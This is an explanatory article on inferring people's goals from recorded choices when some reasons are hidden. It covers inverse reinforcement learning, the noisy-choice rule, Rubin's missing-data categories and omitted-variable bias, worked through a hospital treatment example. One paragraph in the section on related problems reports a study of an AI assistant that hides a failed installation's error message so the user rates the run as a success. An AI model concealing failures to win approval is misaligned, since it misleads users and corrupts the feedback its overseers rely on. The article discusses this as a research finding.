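# Inferring goals from demonstrations when the reasons for some choices are systematically hidden

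## How goals are inferred from choices, and how a reason goes unrecorded

Inferring goals from demonstrations means working out what someone wants from a record of what they chose. A driver who keeps taking a slow coastal road over a fast motorway presumably values the view, and with enough recorded trips an analyst can estimate how many extra minutes the driver will accept for it. Two research fields study this problem. Economists who study discrete choice (choices among separate options, such as car or bus) mainly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Computer scientists, who call the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), mainly want to train machines on tasks whose goal is hard to write down, such as cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that they independently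 arrived at very similar mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences among routes. Recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The demonstrator, or chooser, is the person or system whose choices are recorded. The learner is the analyst or algorithm trying to infer the demonstrator's goals, and the record is everything the learner sees: situations, choices, and sometimes outcomes or stated reasons. A reward function describes a goal numerically by giving each action in each situation a score, and the learner assumes that the demonstrator is trying to make the score high. Often the score is a weighted sum of features, so learning the goal means learning the weights. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success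 in which the learner estimated an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 such features, and engineers then used the result to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Inferring goals from choices relies on the record containing whatever influenced the demonstrator, and often it doesn't. For example, a doctor notices that a patient looks grey and orders a different drug, but the chart lists the drug and not the greyness. A hidden reason is information that influenced a choice but is missing from the record. Economists call this private information. A learner who ignores it can attribute goals to the demonstrator that they never had.

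### The noisy-choice rule

A demonstrator who always took the single highest-scoring action would do the same thing every time the same situation came up. Real people don't, or at least they don't appear to. To cope with this, learners usually assume that people choose noisily: better actions are more likely, but no action is impossible. The standard version makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its reward. For action a in situation s, with reward r(s, a),

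P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) / Σ exp(r(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the demonstrator. The exponential keeps all the numbers positive and the division makes them add up to one. The rule goes by several names, among them softmax, multinomial logit and Boltzmann rationality.

With only two options, A and B, it becomes simpler. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)), as in the derivation in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), gives

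P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The log-odds of choosing A over B, log(P(A) / P(B)), therefore equal the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). The demonstrator picks A half the time when the gap is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 1, and about 90% of the time when it is 2.2. A learner can estimate the gap from how often the demonstrator picks A. Only gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged.

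Many versions of the rule also multiply the reward by a "rationality parameter", β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choice is completely random when β is zero and approaches perfect optimisation as β grows. Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a demonstrator who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can look the same as one who cares little but chooses carefully. Setting β to 1 resolves this ambiguity by convention and puts reward in units of log-odds.

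In the economists' derivation, choices look random only because some of the reasons for them are hidden from the analyst. Rawat and Rust give each action a full score of r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the chooser sees and the analyst does not. The chooser takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the probability that a given action has the highest total is exactly the exponential formula above.

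The standard rule already includes a hidden reason, the shocks, but it assumes that they average zero in every recorded situation, are drawn afresh at each decision, and have no effect on what happens next. A patient's blood pressure violates all three assumptions. It pushes the doctor towards the same treatment each time, persists from one hour to the next, and affects recovery.

IRL researchers tend to derive the same exponential formula differently, by assuming that the demonstrator has a direct preference for randomizing their actions. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would have such a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for alternatives to the formula, including models with other kinds of random noise in the scores. The formula remains in use mainly because it is convenient and its parameters are easy to interpret.

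### Comparisons, and sequences of actions

Much of the data behind today's language models comes from people comparing two outputs and saying which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function r to these comparisons and then train the model to score well on it. They usually model the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model (1952), which gives the probability that a rater prefers output x to output y as 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))). This is the two-option rule with outputs in place of treatments, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also sets out. Each comparison is therefore a demonstration, with the rater as demonstrator. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows that the model also follows from applying an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 to a pair of options.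 The axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer.

Many demonstrations are sequences, in which today's action changes tomorrow's situation. For these, IRL replaces the immediate reward with a long-run value, Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a now plus the rewards the demonstrator can expect afterwards, with later ones usually counting for less. The probability of choosing an action is then proportional to the exponential of its Q value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives both this form and the single-choice version. In a typical method, the learner picks a candidate reward function, computes the values it implies, and adjusts the function until those values make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Arora and Doshi define the problem as finding the reward that best explains the recorded sequences. But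 many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noticed when they introduced IRL in 2000. One of these gives zero to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal.

### Two treatments and a missing blood pressure

In an example adapted from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), doctors choose between Treatment A and Treatment B. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is better for everyone else. The doctors can see each patient's blood pressure, but it may be missing from the record, which would hide the reason for their choice.

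In the original case, the doctors always choose by blood pressure. Under the noisy-choice rule, a probability of exactly one would require an infinite reward gap, so suppose they give A with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. The log-odds of giving A are then log(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, for patients with low pressure and −2.2 for the rest. These are the true reward gaps between A and B, and all the doctors share them. Among 1,000 patients, the expected counts are as follows:

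| Blood pressure | Patients | Given A | Given B | True reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 225 | 25 | +2.2 |
| Not low | 750 | 75 | 675 | −2.2 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | depends on blood pressure |

If the record includes blood pressure, a learner can recover both gaps by counting patients, since log(225/25) is +2.2 and log(75/675) is −2.2. Without blood pressure, the learner has only the bottom row, 300 patients on A and 700 on B. In intermediate cases, the hospital recorded blood pressure for only some patients.

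### How reasons drop out of records

The simplest way for a reason to go missing is for nobody to record it. Benac and colleagues work with hourly intensive care data, with 14 clinical variables and the time in each entry. They caution that even this may omit bedside assessments and other context that the clinicians had. According to earlier studies cited in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, clinicians always seem to know something that the record holds only in part or not at all. Most electronic health record systems let a doctor link a drug to a diagnosis but have no place to record the reasoning that connects them.

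The same difficulty arises in courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received a risk score from an algorithm and could override it. They divide what a judge knows into information that the algorithm also has and private information that it lacks. In a survey about decisions to impose money bail, the judges who were better at predicting misconduct put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker predictors put more weight on demographic factors such as race. So a hidden reason need not be a good one. It is also hidden only from a particular learner, since the economists could see a meaningful part of the private information that the algorithm lacked.

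Sometimes the demonstrator would have willingly given the reason, but nobody asked. The hospital ordering systems described in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* let staff see how a patient's treatment had changed over time, but had no place to document why. When a pharmacist queried a prescription, doctors often struggled to tell whether a colleague had intended it or made a mistake. A learner with the same records is unlikely to do better than trained doctors in the same hospital.

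Preference data for AI systems records even less. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) sets out a format in which each entry is a pair of behaviours and which one the rater preferred. If one rater rejects an answer because it contains a false date and another rejects it because it sounds rude, their entries are identical.

Privacy rules remove reasons that somebody wrote down. For some years, until a rule change in early 2017, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid withheld all insurance claims related to substance use disorders from the data it gave to researchers. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Long-term Concurrent Use of Stimulants*, a study of people taking stimulants and opioids together, relied on Medicaid files from 1999 to 2010, most of which the researchers had obtained before the suppression began.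 A learner trying to infer from a redacted file how doctors weigh the risks of opioids would see who got the drug, but not the addiction treatment that led a doctor to refuse it to somebody else.

Finally, some reasons are too awkward to write down. Patients in a growing number of countries can read their doctors' notes online, and *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of how this affects the notes. In the studies that measured this, between 15% and 52% of clinicians said they had become less candid. They reported leaving out domestic violence, tentative diagnoses of serious illness, and "gut feelings" that might have helped the next doctor. Some kept private "shadow records". This evidence is mostly self-reported. Only eight of the studies examined actual notes, and they typically found small to moderate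 changes in content, so the percentages may overstate how much was left out. Still, mental health staff interviewed for *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* also considered omitting violence or abuse altogether, and some had used vague terms for sensitive matters even before patients could read the notes.

When a reason is left out because it is awkward, rather than because of a gap in the form, its content affects whether it is recorded. Someone may leave a violent husband out of notes that would include a sprained ankle. Statisticians distinguish such omissions from haphazard ones, which are much easier to correct.

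### Four problems that resemble this one

Hidden reasons are easy to confuse with other problems in which somebody lacks information. The remedies differ, so it helps to keep them apart.

Some facts are hidden from both the demonstrator and the learner, a case that Benac and colleagues set aside in a footnote. Suppose a patient has a slow internal bleed that no test has picked up. The bleed will affect the patient's outcome, but it could not have influenced the doctor's choice, because the doctor did not know about it. The record therefore omits no reason for the choice, though the learner may still need to model the doctor's uncertainty.

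In other cases a rater sees less than the system being rated. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI assistant that installs software for a user. The installation fails, and the assistant discards the error message. The user sees a clean log, assumes all went well, and prefers this run to one in which the error was visible. Here the person choosing knows too little, whereas a person with a hidden reason knows more than the learner. Training on such ratings rewards appearing to succeed, and a fuller account of the rater's thinking would not by itself reveal to the learner that the installation had failed.

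False beliefs resemble hidden reasons more closely. Dandekar and colleagues describe a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. The rater picks the cliff road in the mistaken belief that the car will drive perfectly once trained. A learner who takes the choice at face value may conclude that the rater cares little about safety. The record omits the belief, just as it would omit a hidden reason, and the two can look alike to the learner. But a hidden reason is true, and recording it would make the choice look sensible, whereas recording the true facts about this car would make the choice look worse. The learner therefore needs to estimate the mistaken belief itself. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimated people's wrong ideas about how their actions affected the environment,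 and this let them infer people's intentions more accurately in simulations and in a study with 12 participants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) also warns that treating such beliefs as random error can lead to mistaken conclusions about what people want.

Records can also pool people with different goals. In the example of the two treatments, suppose now that blood pressure plays no part. A quarter of the doctors favour A and give it to 90% of their patients. The rest favour B and give A to only 10%. If each doctor treats the same number of patients, the totals for 1,000 patients are 300 on A and 700 on B, as before. Several IRL methods would explain those totals with two groups of doctors who have different reward functions, whereas Benac and colleagues keep one shared reward function and attribute the variation to missing observations. We can't tell from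 the totals which is right. A record that identified the doctors could help if they all saw a similar mix of patients. Each doctor would then give A about 30% of the time if the cause were a hidden blood pressure, while a difference in goals would leave some near 90% and the rest near 10%.

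## When reasons are missing at random and when they are not

When a hospital charts blood pressure for only some patients, a learner's simplest option is to drop the patients without a reading and fit the noisy-choice rule to the rest. Researchers often drop incomplete cases, and some statistical software does so by default. Lin and Liu (2026), in *When Listwise Deletion Works*, reviewed 158 observational studies from two leading political science journals. In 80 of them, the researchers stated or implied that they had dropped incomplete cases, while in only 11 did they describe a statistical model for filling in the gaps. Whether a learner who drops these patients infers the doctors' goals correctly depends on why the readings are missing.

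### Rubin's three cases

The standard classification comes from *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. The definitions use an indicator R, which is 1 if the hospital charted a patient's blood pressure and 0 if it didn't. Let x be the blood pressure, a the treatment, and s everything else in the chart. The recording rate, P(R = 1 | s, a, x), is the probability that the hospital charts the blood pressure given all three.

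- Readings are missing completely at random if the recording rate is the same for every patient, so that P(R = 1 | s, a, x) is a constant.
- Readings are missing at random if the rate may vary with s and a, but not with the pressure itself once s and a are known: P(R = 1 | s, a, x) = P(R = 1 | s, a).
- Readings are missing not at random if the rate still varies with x among patients who have the same s and a.

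If a computer fault wipes a random fifth of the readings, those readings are missing completely at random. If the pharmacy requires a reading before it releases Treatment A but not Treatment B, readings will be missing far more often for patients on B. Statisticians still call this missing at random, because among patients on the same treatment, those with low pressure are as likely to have a reading as the others. But if doctors mostly chart the pressures that alarm them, the readings are missing not at random.

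Whether a hospital record includes a test result often depends on what worried the doctor. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, studied laboratory tests in All of Us, a large US research database. Doctors measure white blood cells at routine check-ups, and 96.3% of participants in the white blood cell analysis had a count. Doctors typically order a C-reactive protein test only when they suspect inflammation, and 26.2% of participants in the C-reactive protein analysis had a result.

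Even statisticians use these terms differently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's paper never mentioned "missing completely at random", and that later authors differ over whether "missing at random" concerns only the pattern of gaps that arose or every pattern that could have arisen. Two statisticians once disagreed in print about whether a dataset with no gaps was missing at random. The definitions above cover every possible pattern, as do those of Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. The label also depends on which variables the learner has. Under the pharmacy's rule, readings would be missing not at random for a learner who couldn't see the treatments, because patients with low pressure get A more often.

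### Missing reasons, choices, outcomes and patients

Economists have a second set of terms, which describe what is missing. A value is censored if the case is in the record but the value is absent or known only up to a limit, as when a monitor displays "under 60" for every pressure below 60. Truncation removes the whole case. Heckman (2023), in the econometrics lecture notes *Definition of Samples*, calls a sample truncated when nobody knows how many cases the inclusion rule excluded. Selection is broader and means that one variable determines whether the analyst sees another. For example, how worried the doctor is may determine whether the blood pressure appears in the record.

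A hospital chart that lists the treatment but not the pressure is missing the reason. The learner can at least count such charts. The choice itself is missing if a patient moves to another hospital before anyone enters the order. A missing outcome matters less to a learner who works only from choices, but it makes it harder to check whether the choices were good. In bail cases, for example, a court can find out whether a defendant would offend before trial only if the judge releases them. The whole demonstration is missing if a patient receives treatment in a corridor and never gets a chart. A record truncated in this way contains no gaps, so the learner can't tell from it that anything is missing.

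It also matters whether the reason is ever recorded. If the hospital never charts blood pressure, the recording rate is zero for every patient. Because that rate is constant, the readings are technically missing completely at random, but this doesn't help a learner who has only the totals of 300 patients on A and 700 on B. Mathur and colleagues rule out this situation by separately assuming that complete cases have some chance of occurring whatever the values of the variables.

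This assumption also fails if the form includes a field for the pressure only when the doctor orders A. The learner would then have the pressure for the 300 patients on A, 225 of whom had low pressure, but not for the 700 on B. It could not distinguish doctors who respond strongly to low pressure from doctors who ignore it in a hospital where three quarters of all patients have it. An outside count showing that 250 of the 1,000 patients had low pressure would settle this, because subtracting the 225 on A leaves 25 on B.

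### What happens when the learner drops the gaps

Suppose now that every kind of patient has some chance of a reading, and that the learner keeps only the patients who have one. Write ρ(a, x) for the recording rate among patients with pressure x on treatment a. (The rest of the chart, s, plays no part in the example.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recorded patient with pressure x received A is

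P(A | x, R = 1) = ρ(A, x) P(A | x) / P(R = 1 | x).

The formula for B is the same with B in place of A. Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator and leaves

P(A | x, R = 1) / P(B | x, R = 1) = [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] × [ρ(A, x) / ρ(B, x)].

The odds among recorded cases therefore equal the true odds times the ratio of A's recording rate to B's. In log-odds, the learner's estimate of the reward gap is the true gap plus ln(ρ(A, x) / ρ(B, x)). The overall share of missing readings does not appear in the formula. If the hospital loses 90% of its readings, but equally often for A and B at each pressure, the estimate is still right on average, though noisier.

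A fitted choice model would express the doctors' goals with two numbers. The intercept, −2.2, is the reward gap for patients whose pressure is not low. The preference weight on low pressure is how much low pressure raises the log-odds of choosing A. Low pressure raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the weight is ln 81, or 4.39. The table gives the expected number of recorded patients under three patterns of recording, and what the learner would estimate from each.

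| Recording rate | Low pressure: A / B | Not low: A / B | Estimated gap, low | Estimated gap, not low | Weight on low pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 225 / 25 | 75 / 675 | +2.2 | −2.2 | 4.39 |
| Depends on pressure: 0.8 if low, 0.2 if not | 180 / 20 | 15 / 135 | +2.2 | −2.2 | 4.39 |
| Depends on treatment: 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B | 180 / 5 | 60 / 135 | +3.6 | −0.8 | 4.39 |
| Depends on both: 0.8 for A at low pressure, 0.2 otherwise | 180 / 5 | 15 / 135 | +3.6 | −2.2 | 5.78 |

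When recording depends on pressure alone, the readings are missing not at random, but the learner still gets everything right. The two treatments have equal recording rates at each pressure, so the ratio is 1. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) show in *Missing data* that this holds for regression models in general, provided the model is correctly specified. A regression describes the choices made at each pressure, and the recorded patients are typical of all patients at the same pressure, though not of patients overall. About 56% of the recorded patients received A, against 30% of all patients, so a learner who only counted treatments among the recorded cases would greatly overestimate how often A is chosen.

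When recording depends on the treatment alone, the ratio is 4 at both pressures. Both gaps rise by ln 4, or 1.39, so the difference between them, the weight, stays at 4.39. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015) set out this result for medical studies in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*. It also explains why researchers running a case-control study can recruit people with a disease at a much higher rate than people without it and still estimate how strongly a factor such as smoking raises the odds of the disease.

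Epidemiologists can often do without the intercept, but someone inferring goals usually can't, because the intercept is part of the goal. Without a correction, the doctors here would seem willing to give A to 31% of patients whose pressure is not low, when the true figure is 10%. The learner can correct this because it sees every treatment, so it can work out that the hospital charted 240 of the 300 patients on A and 140 of the 700 on B. The first rate is four times the second, so the learner can subtract ln 4 from the intercept or reweight the cases.

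The estimated weight stays correct only because the noisy-choice rule works in odds. According to Carpenter and Smuk, recording that depends on the outcome biases every coefficient in an ordinary linear regression. Even with the noisy-choice rule, estimates of differences in probability are wrong. Low pressure actually raises the chance of A by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%, but the increase among the recorded cases is only 67 points.

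A choice between A and B may also hide differences of degree, such as how sure the doctor was, and doctors might write more when the decision was close. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examines cases where recording depends on a continuous quantity that the data reduce to a yes or no. The estimated odds ratio is then biased, though the bias was very small when the quantity only weakly affected recording, even with most of the data missing, and grew as the effect strengthened. Doctors who give A at low pressure are probably surer than doctors who give it at normal pressure. If their certainty affects what they write down, recording depends on the pressure as well as the treatment.

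The final row of the table shows such joint dependence. Doctors who give A because of low pressure chart the reading 80% of the time, perhaps because it justifies the decision, and everyone else charts it 20% of the time. The ratio of charting rates is 4 at low pressure and 1 otherwise. The weight therefore rises by ln 4, to ln 324 (5.78), and the learner greatly overestimates how strongly doctors respond to low pressure.

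Joint dependence doesn't always distort the weight. Bartlett and colleagues show that the weight is not distorted if the recording rate is the product of one factor that depends on the reason and another that depends on the choice. Suppose nurses measure low pressures more reliably, and the pharmacy separately requires paperwork for A. The ratio of the recording rates for A and B is then the same at every pressure, so only the intercept changes. With several features in the model, the distortion can also be limited to one of them. If doctors chart more fully when they give A to elderly patients, but pressure doesn't affect what they chart, the weight on age will be wrong but the weight on pressure will still be right.

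Data that are missing not at random do not always bias an estimate. Lin and Liu illustrate this with a simulation in which they tried to recover a treatment effect whose true size was 1. They deleted a quarter of the values of one background variable in three ways, all of them missing not at random. When deletion depended only on the variable's own value, dropping the incomplete cases gave the right answer. When it also depended on a hidden cause of the outcome, dropping them gave a biased answer that reweighting could correct. When the influence of that hidden cause varied with the treatment, nothing they tried worked, and the estimated effect was double the true one in two of the three groups of cases they compared.

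### Silence as evidence

The learner could keep patients without a reading by guessing their blood pressure from similar patients who have one. This assumes that a missing reading carries no information about pressure, which is badly wrong when recording depends on both treatment and pressure, as in the final row of the table. The hospital recorded pressure for 195 of the 300 patients on A, and 180 of these (92%) had low pressure. Of the 105 without a reading, 45 (43%) had low pressure. A missing reading for a patient on A therefore means the pressure was probably normal, because doctors who saw low pressure and gave A usually recorded it. For patients on B, a missing reading carries no information, since about 3.6% had low pressure with or without one.

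A learner who assumes that 92% of the uncharted patients on A also had low pressure will estimate gaps of +2.4 and −3.4. The weight, which is the difference between these gaps, is still inflated at 5.78. The intercept, which was right when the learner left out the uncharted patients, is now wrong too.

Filling in the missing values works when recording depends only on the treatment. Then 75% of patients on A had low pressure whether or not anyone recorded it, and the filled-in table reproduces both true differences. When recording depends only on the pressure, dropping the records with missing values gives the right answer, while filling them in gives +1.1 and −3.3. The guidance that Lin and Liu collect from earlier work follows the same pattern, and no single method is always safe.

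Predicting the missing results more accurately does not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues compared nine methods for data with missing test results, four of which used machine learning to predict those results. These four were more precise when their assumptions about recording held. When results were missing not at random, they could report too many false associations, even in settings where dropping the incomplete cases was safe. A model trained on tests that doctors ordered because they were worried may predict poorly for patients nobody was worried about.

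When a record omits a reason, that reason may be more or less likely to have applied, depending on who keeps the record and why. Where doctors often leave domestic violence out of notes that patients can read online, a note that gives no cause for an injury may raise the probability that violence caused it.

### Why the record rarely settles the matter

The learner usually can't tell from the record which pattern of recording produced it. In the final row of the first table, the learner sees four counts of patients with readings, 180, 5, 15 and 135, and knows that 105 patients on A and 560 on B have none. Three hospitals with different doctors and different charting habits could all have produced exactly these numbers.

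| Recording depends on | Recording rates | Low pressure among the 105 on A | Low pressure among the 560 on B | True gap, low | True gap, not low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and pressure | 0.8 for A at low pressure, 0.2 otherwise | 45 | 20 | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| Treatment alone | 0.65 for A, 0.20 for B | 97 | 20 | +2.4 | −3.4 |
| Pressure alone | 0.81 if low, 0.19 if not | 43 | 1 | +3.6 | −2.2 |

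The hospitals differ only in how many of the uncharted patients had low pressure, which the charts omit. Even a million charts would not help, because they would have the same proportions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the general problem as one where the overall distribution is a mixture of recorded and unrecorded cases, and the sampling process gives no information about the unrecorded ones. Assuming that the two groups are alike gives a single answer, but the data cannot refute that assumption.

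Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove the stronger result that any model in which data are missing not at random has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the record exactly as well but makes different predictions about the missing values. Once fitted, the original model has one part that describes the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, and another that describes the missing values given the recorded ones. The data constrain only the first part, so replacing the second with the version that missing at random would imply doesn't change the fit. In the table, the hospital where recording depends on treatment alone is this counterpart. Mathur and colleagues note that each record has only one such counterpart, provided that complete cases are always possible. But according to *Formal and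 Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data (2008)*, several missing-not-at-random models can also fit equally well, so goodness of fit can't be used to choose among them.

The record does contain some clues. In the example, the hospital charted 65% of patients on A and 20% of those on B, which rules out missing completely at random. But a gap like this can arise even if the treatment doesn't affect recording. If recording depended on pressure alone, as in the first table, the figures would be 65% and 22%, because patients on A tend to have low pressure.

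Bartlett and colleagues recommend modelling which cases have missing data. They did this for 16,327 British flight crew, 643 of whom had no recorded body mass index. Age, sex, flying hours and type of route predicted whether the value was missing. Death during the study, the outcome of interest, did not predict this after they adjusted for the other variables. It was therefore plausible that excluding crew with missing values would not bias the results. They caution that such checks cannot be definitive, because associations can cancel out and hide a pattern of missing data that would cause bias.

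Stronger assumptions can sometimes be tested. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models (2022)* considers models of two yes-or-no variables, either of which may be missing. Some of these models have only seven parameters, fewer than it takes to describe the observed data without restrictions, so the data can contradict them. Such a test can reject a particular account of how the gaps arose, but it can't establish that the data are missing at random, because some missing-at-random model will fit whatever data are observed.

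Analysts therefore have to justify the missing-at-random assumption from knowledge of how the hospital works, such as who takes the readings and what the forms require. Mathur and colleagues argue for this kind of justification, and they warn against the common advice to add every available variable in the hope of making the assumption true. In their analysis of changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, adding income to the model appeared to make the assumption false and pulled the estimated effects towards zero. New data would be more decisive, because the learner could tell the three hospitals apart if staff could recover the blood pressure for a large enough random sample of the uncharted patients on each treatment.

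## What a learner gets wrong when it ignores the hidden reason

Suppose the hospital never records blood pressure. The learner has data on 1,000 patients, 300 on Treatment A and 700 on Treatment B, and fits the noisy-choice rule as though nothing were missing. The fit will look fine, but the inferred goal may be wrong. The size of the error depends on how blood pressure relates to the recorded data, and how much the error matters depends on how the inferred goal will be used.

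### Good reasons mistaken for noise

With only the totals, the learner can estimate just one reward gap for all patients, ln(300/700), or −0.85. It infers that the doctors mildly prefer B for every patient, so it counts all 300 choices of A, 30% of decisions, as errors. The doctors actually chose the lower-reward treatment for only 100 patients, 75 with normal pressure who got A and 25 with low pressure who got B. Three quarters of the choices the learner counts as errors were therefore good decisions, and it misses the 25 real errors among the patients on B.

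No patient has a gap close to the learner's estimate of −0.85. The estimate also differs from the average of the true gaps, −1.10, because the learner in effect averages the probabilities of choosing A and then converts the result to log-odds, instead of averaging the log-odds directly.

In the original example, where the doctors are perfectly consistent, Benac and colleagues note that conventional IRL might conclude that B has the higher reward and that 25% of the doctors act sub-optimally. The same mistake can also appear as a low estimate of the rationality parameter, β. A learner that assumed B was better by 2.2 for every patient would estimate β at 0.85/2.2, or 0.39, when the true value is 1, because it would treat choices made for a hidden reason as errors.

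*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows this happening with a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot estimated both the demonstrator's goal and β, but it could only consider goals built from three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, it identified the right goal and gave β its highest value. After a real person's imperfect demonstration of the same goal, it still identified the goal but gave β a lower value. A third demonstration perfectly kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the three features. The robot assigned almost equal probability to every goal it could represent and put β at its lowest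 values, which meant it rated this perfect demonstration as less rational than the imperfect one.

Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the robot's model is inadequate, and suggest that the robot could then stop and ask what the person wants. But they caution that the robot may sometimes explain a person's input fairly well using the wrong features, and so mistake a missing goal for slight noise.

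Some hospital software is built on the assumption that unusual choices are often mistakes. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes a system that compares each patient's treatment with the records of past patients and raises an alert when the treatment looks unusual. Its designers conjecture that such alerts will help identify medical errors. They tested it on the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients, and a panel of 15 critical care experts assessed some of the alerts. Expert review is a sensible precaution, because a system without blood pressure data would tend to flag the patients on A, most of whom got the right drug.

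### A preference that does not exist

So far the record has contained only treatments. Suppose it also gives each patient's age. Half the patients are old, and low pressure occurs in 40% of the old and 10% of the young. The doctors still care only about blood pressure.

| Patients | Given A, low pressure | Given A, pressure not low | Given A, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 180 of 200 (90%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
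| Young | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 450 (10%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

At each pressure, the doctors treat old and young patients identically. But the learner has access to only the last column, where old patients receive A far more often. It estimates the preference weight on age as ln(0.42/0.58) − ln(0.18/0.82), or 1.19, when the true weight is zero. The doctors appear to more than triple the odds of A simply because a patient is old.

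This is omitted-variable bias, and it is easiest to follow in linear regression. Let y be the choice or outcome, x the recorded feature and u the hidden reason. Leaving out the intercepts, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out three equations:

- the long regression, which includes the hidden reason: y = β₁x + β₂u + ε
- the short regression, which omits it: y = γx + e
- the relation between the hidden reason and the recorded feature: u = δx + v

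(Here β₁ and β₂ are regression coefficients and have nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) Substituting the third equation into the first gives

γ = β₁ + δβ₂.

The learner is meant to estimate β₁ but estimates γ instead, so its error is δβ₂. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula and statisticians call it Cochran's formula. The error is zero if the hidden reason doesn't affect the choice (β₂ = 0) or has no linear relation to the recorded feature (δ = 0).

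The formula is exact in the example if the learner measures differences in probability instead of log-odds. Low pressure raises the probability of A by 0.8, and the probability of low pressure is 0.3 higher among the old. The product, 0.24, equals the full difference between 42% and 18%.

Stanghellini and Doretti (2018), in *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models*, derive an exact log-odds formula for the case where the hidden reason is either present or absent. The formula compares how strongly treatment and low pressure are associated in each age group. Among the young, 50% of patients on A have low pressure, against 1.2% of those on B, a ratio of 41. Among the old, the ratio is 12.4. The false age weight is ln(41/12.4), again 1.19.

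Age may well cause low pressure, but not the other way round. In other cases the hidden reason influences both the choice and the recorded feature, which makes it a confounder. For example, if doctors sent patients with low pressure to a particular ward and also gave them A, they would appear to favour A for anyone on that ward. Stanghellini and Doretti's formula is the same in both cases. A rater who cares only about accuracy could likewise seem to like long answers, if longer ones tend to be more accurate.

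Inferring a false preference is a serious error in studies of discrimination. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) give the example of loan officers who consider an applicant's payment history. If payment history correlates with race but is missing from the data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. They call omitted-variable bias "the rule rather than the exception" because researchers can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision.

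Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated how large this bias was in New York City. The pretrial release rate there was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, Arnold and colleagues could estimate the average risk of misconduct in each group and compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of the gap remained, so omitted-variable bias accounted for the other third or so. They found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race to predict risk, so even the 4.2 points don't purely measure what the judges wanted.

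A hidden reason can also conceal a real preference. Suppose the doctors were reluctant to give A to old patients, with a true age weight of about −2.5. They would then give A to roughly 18% of old patients, the same share as for young patients, and the learner would find no age preference. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) describes a similar result for simulated prosecutors whose charging decisions are based partly on a police officer's report. An analysis that omitted the report underestimated the prosecutors' discrimination in every simulated case.

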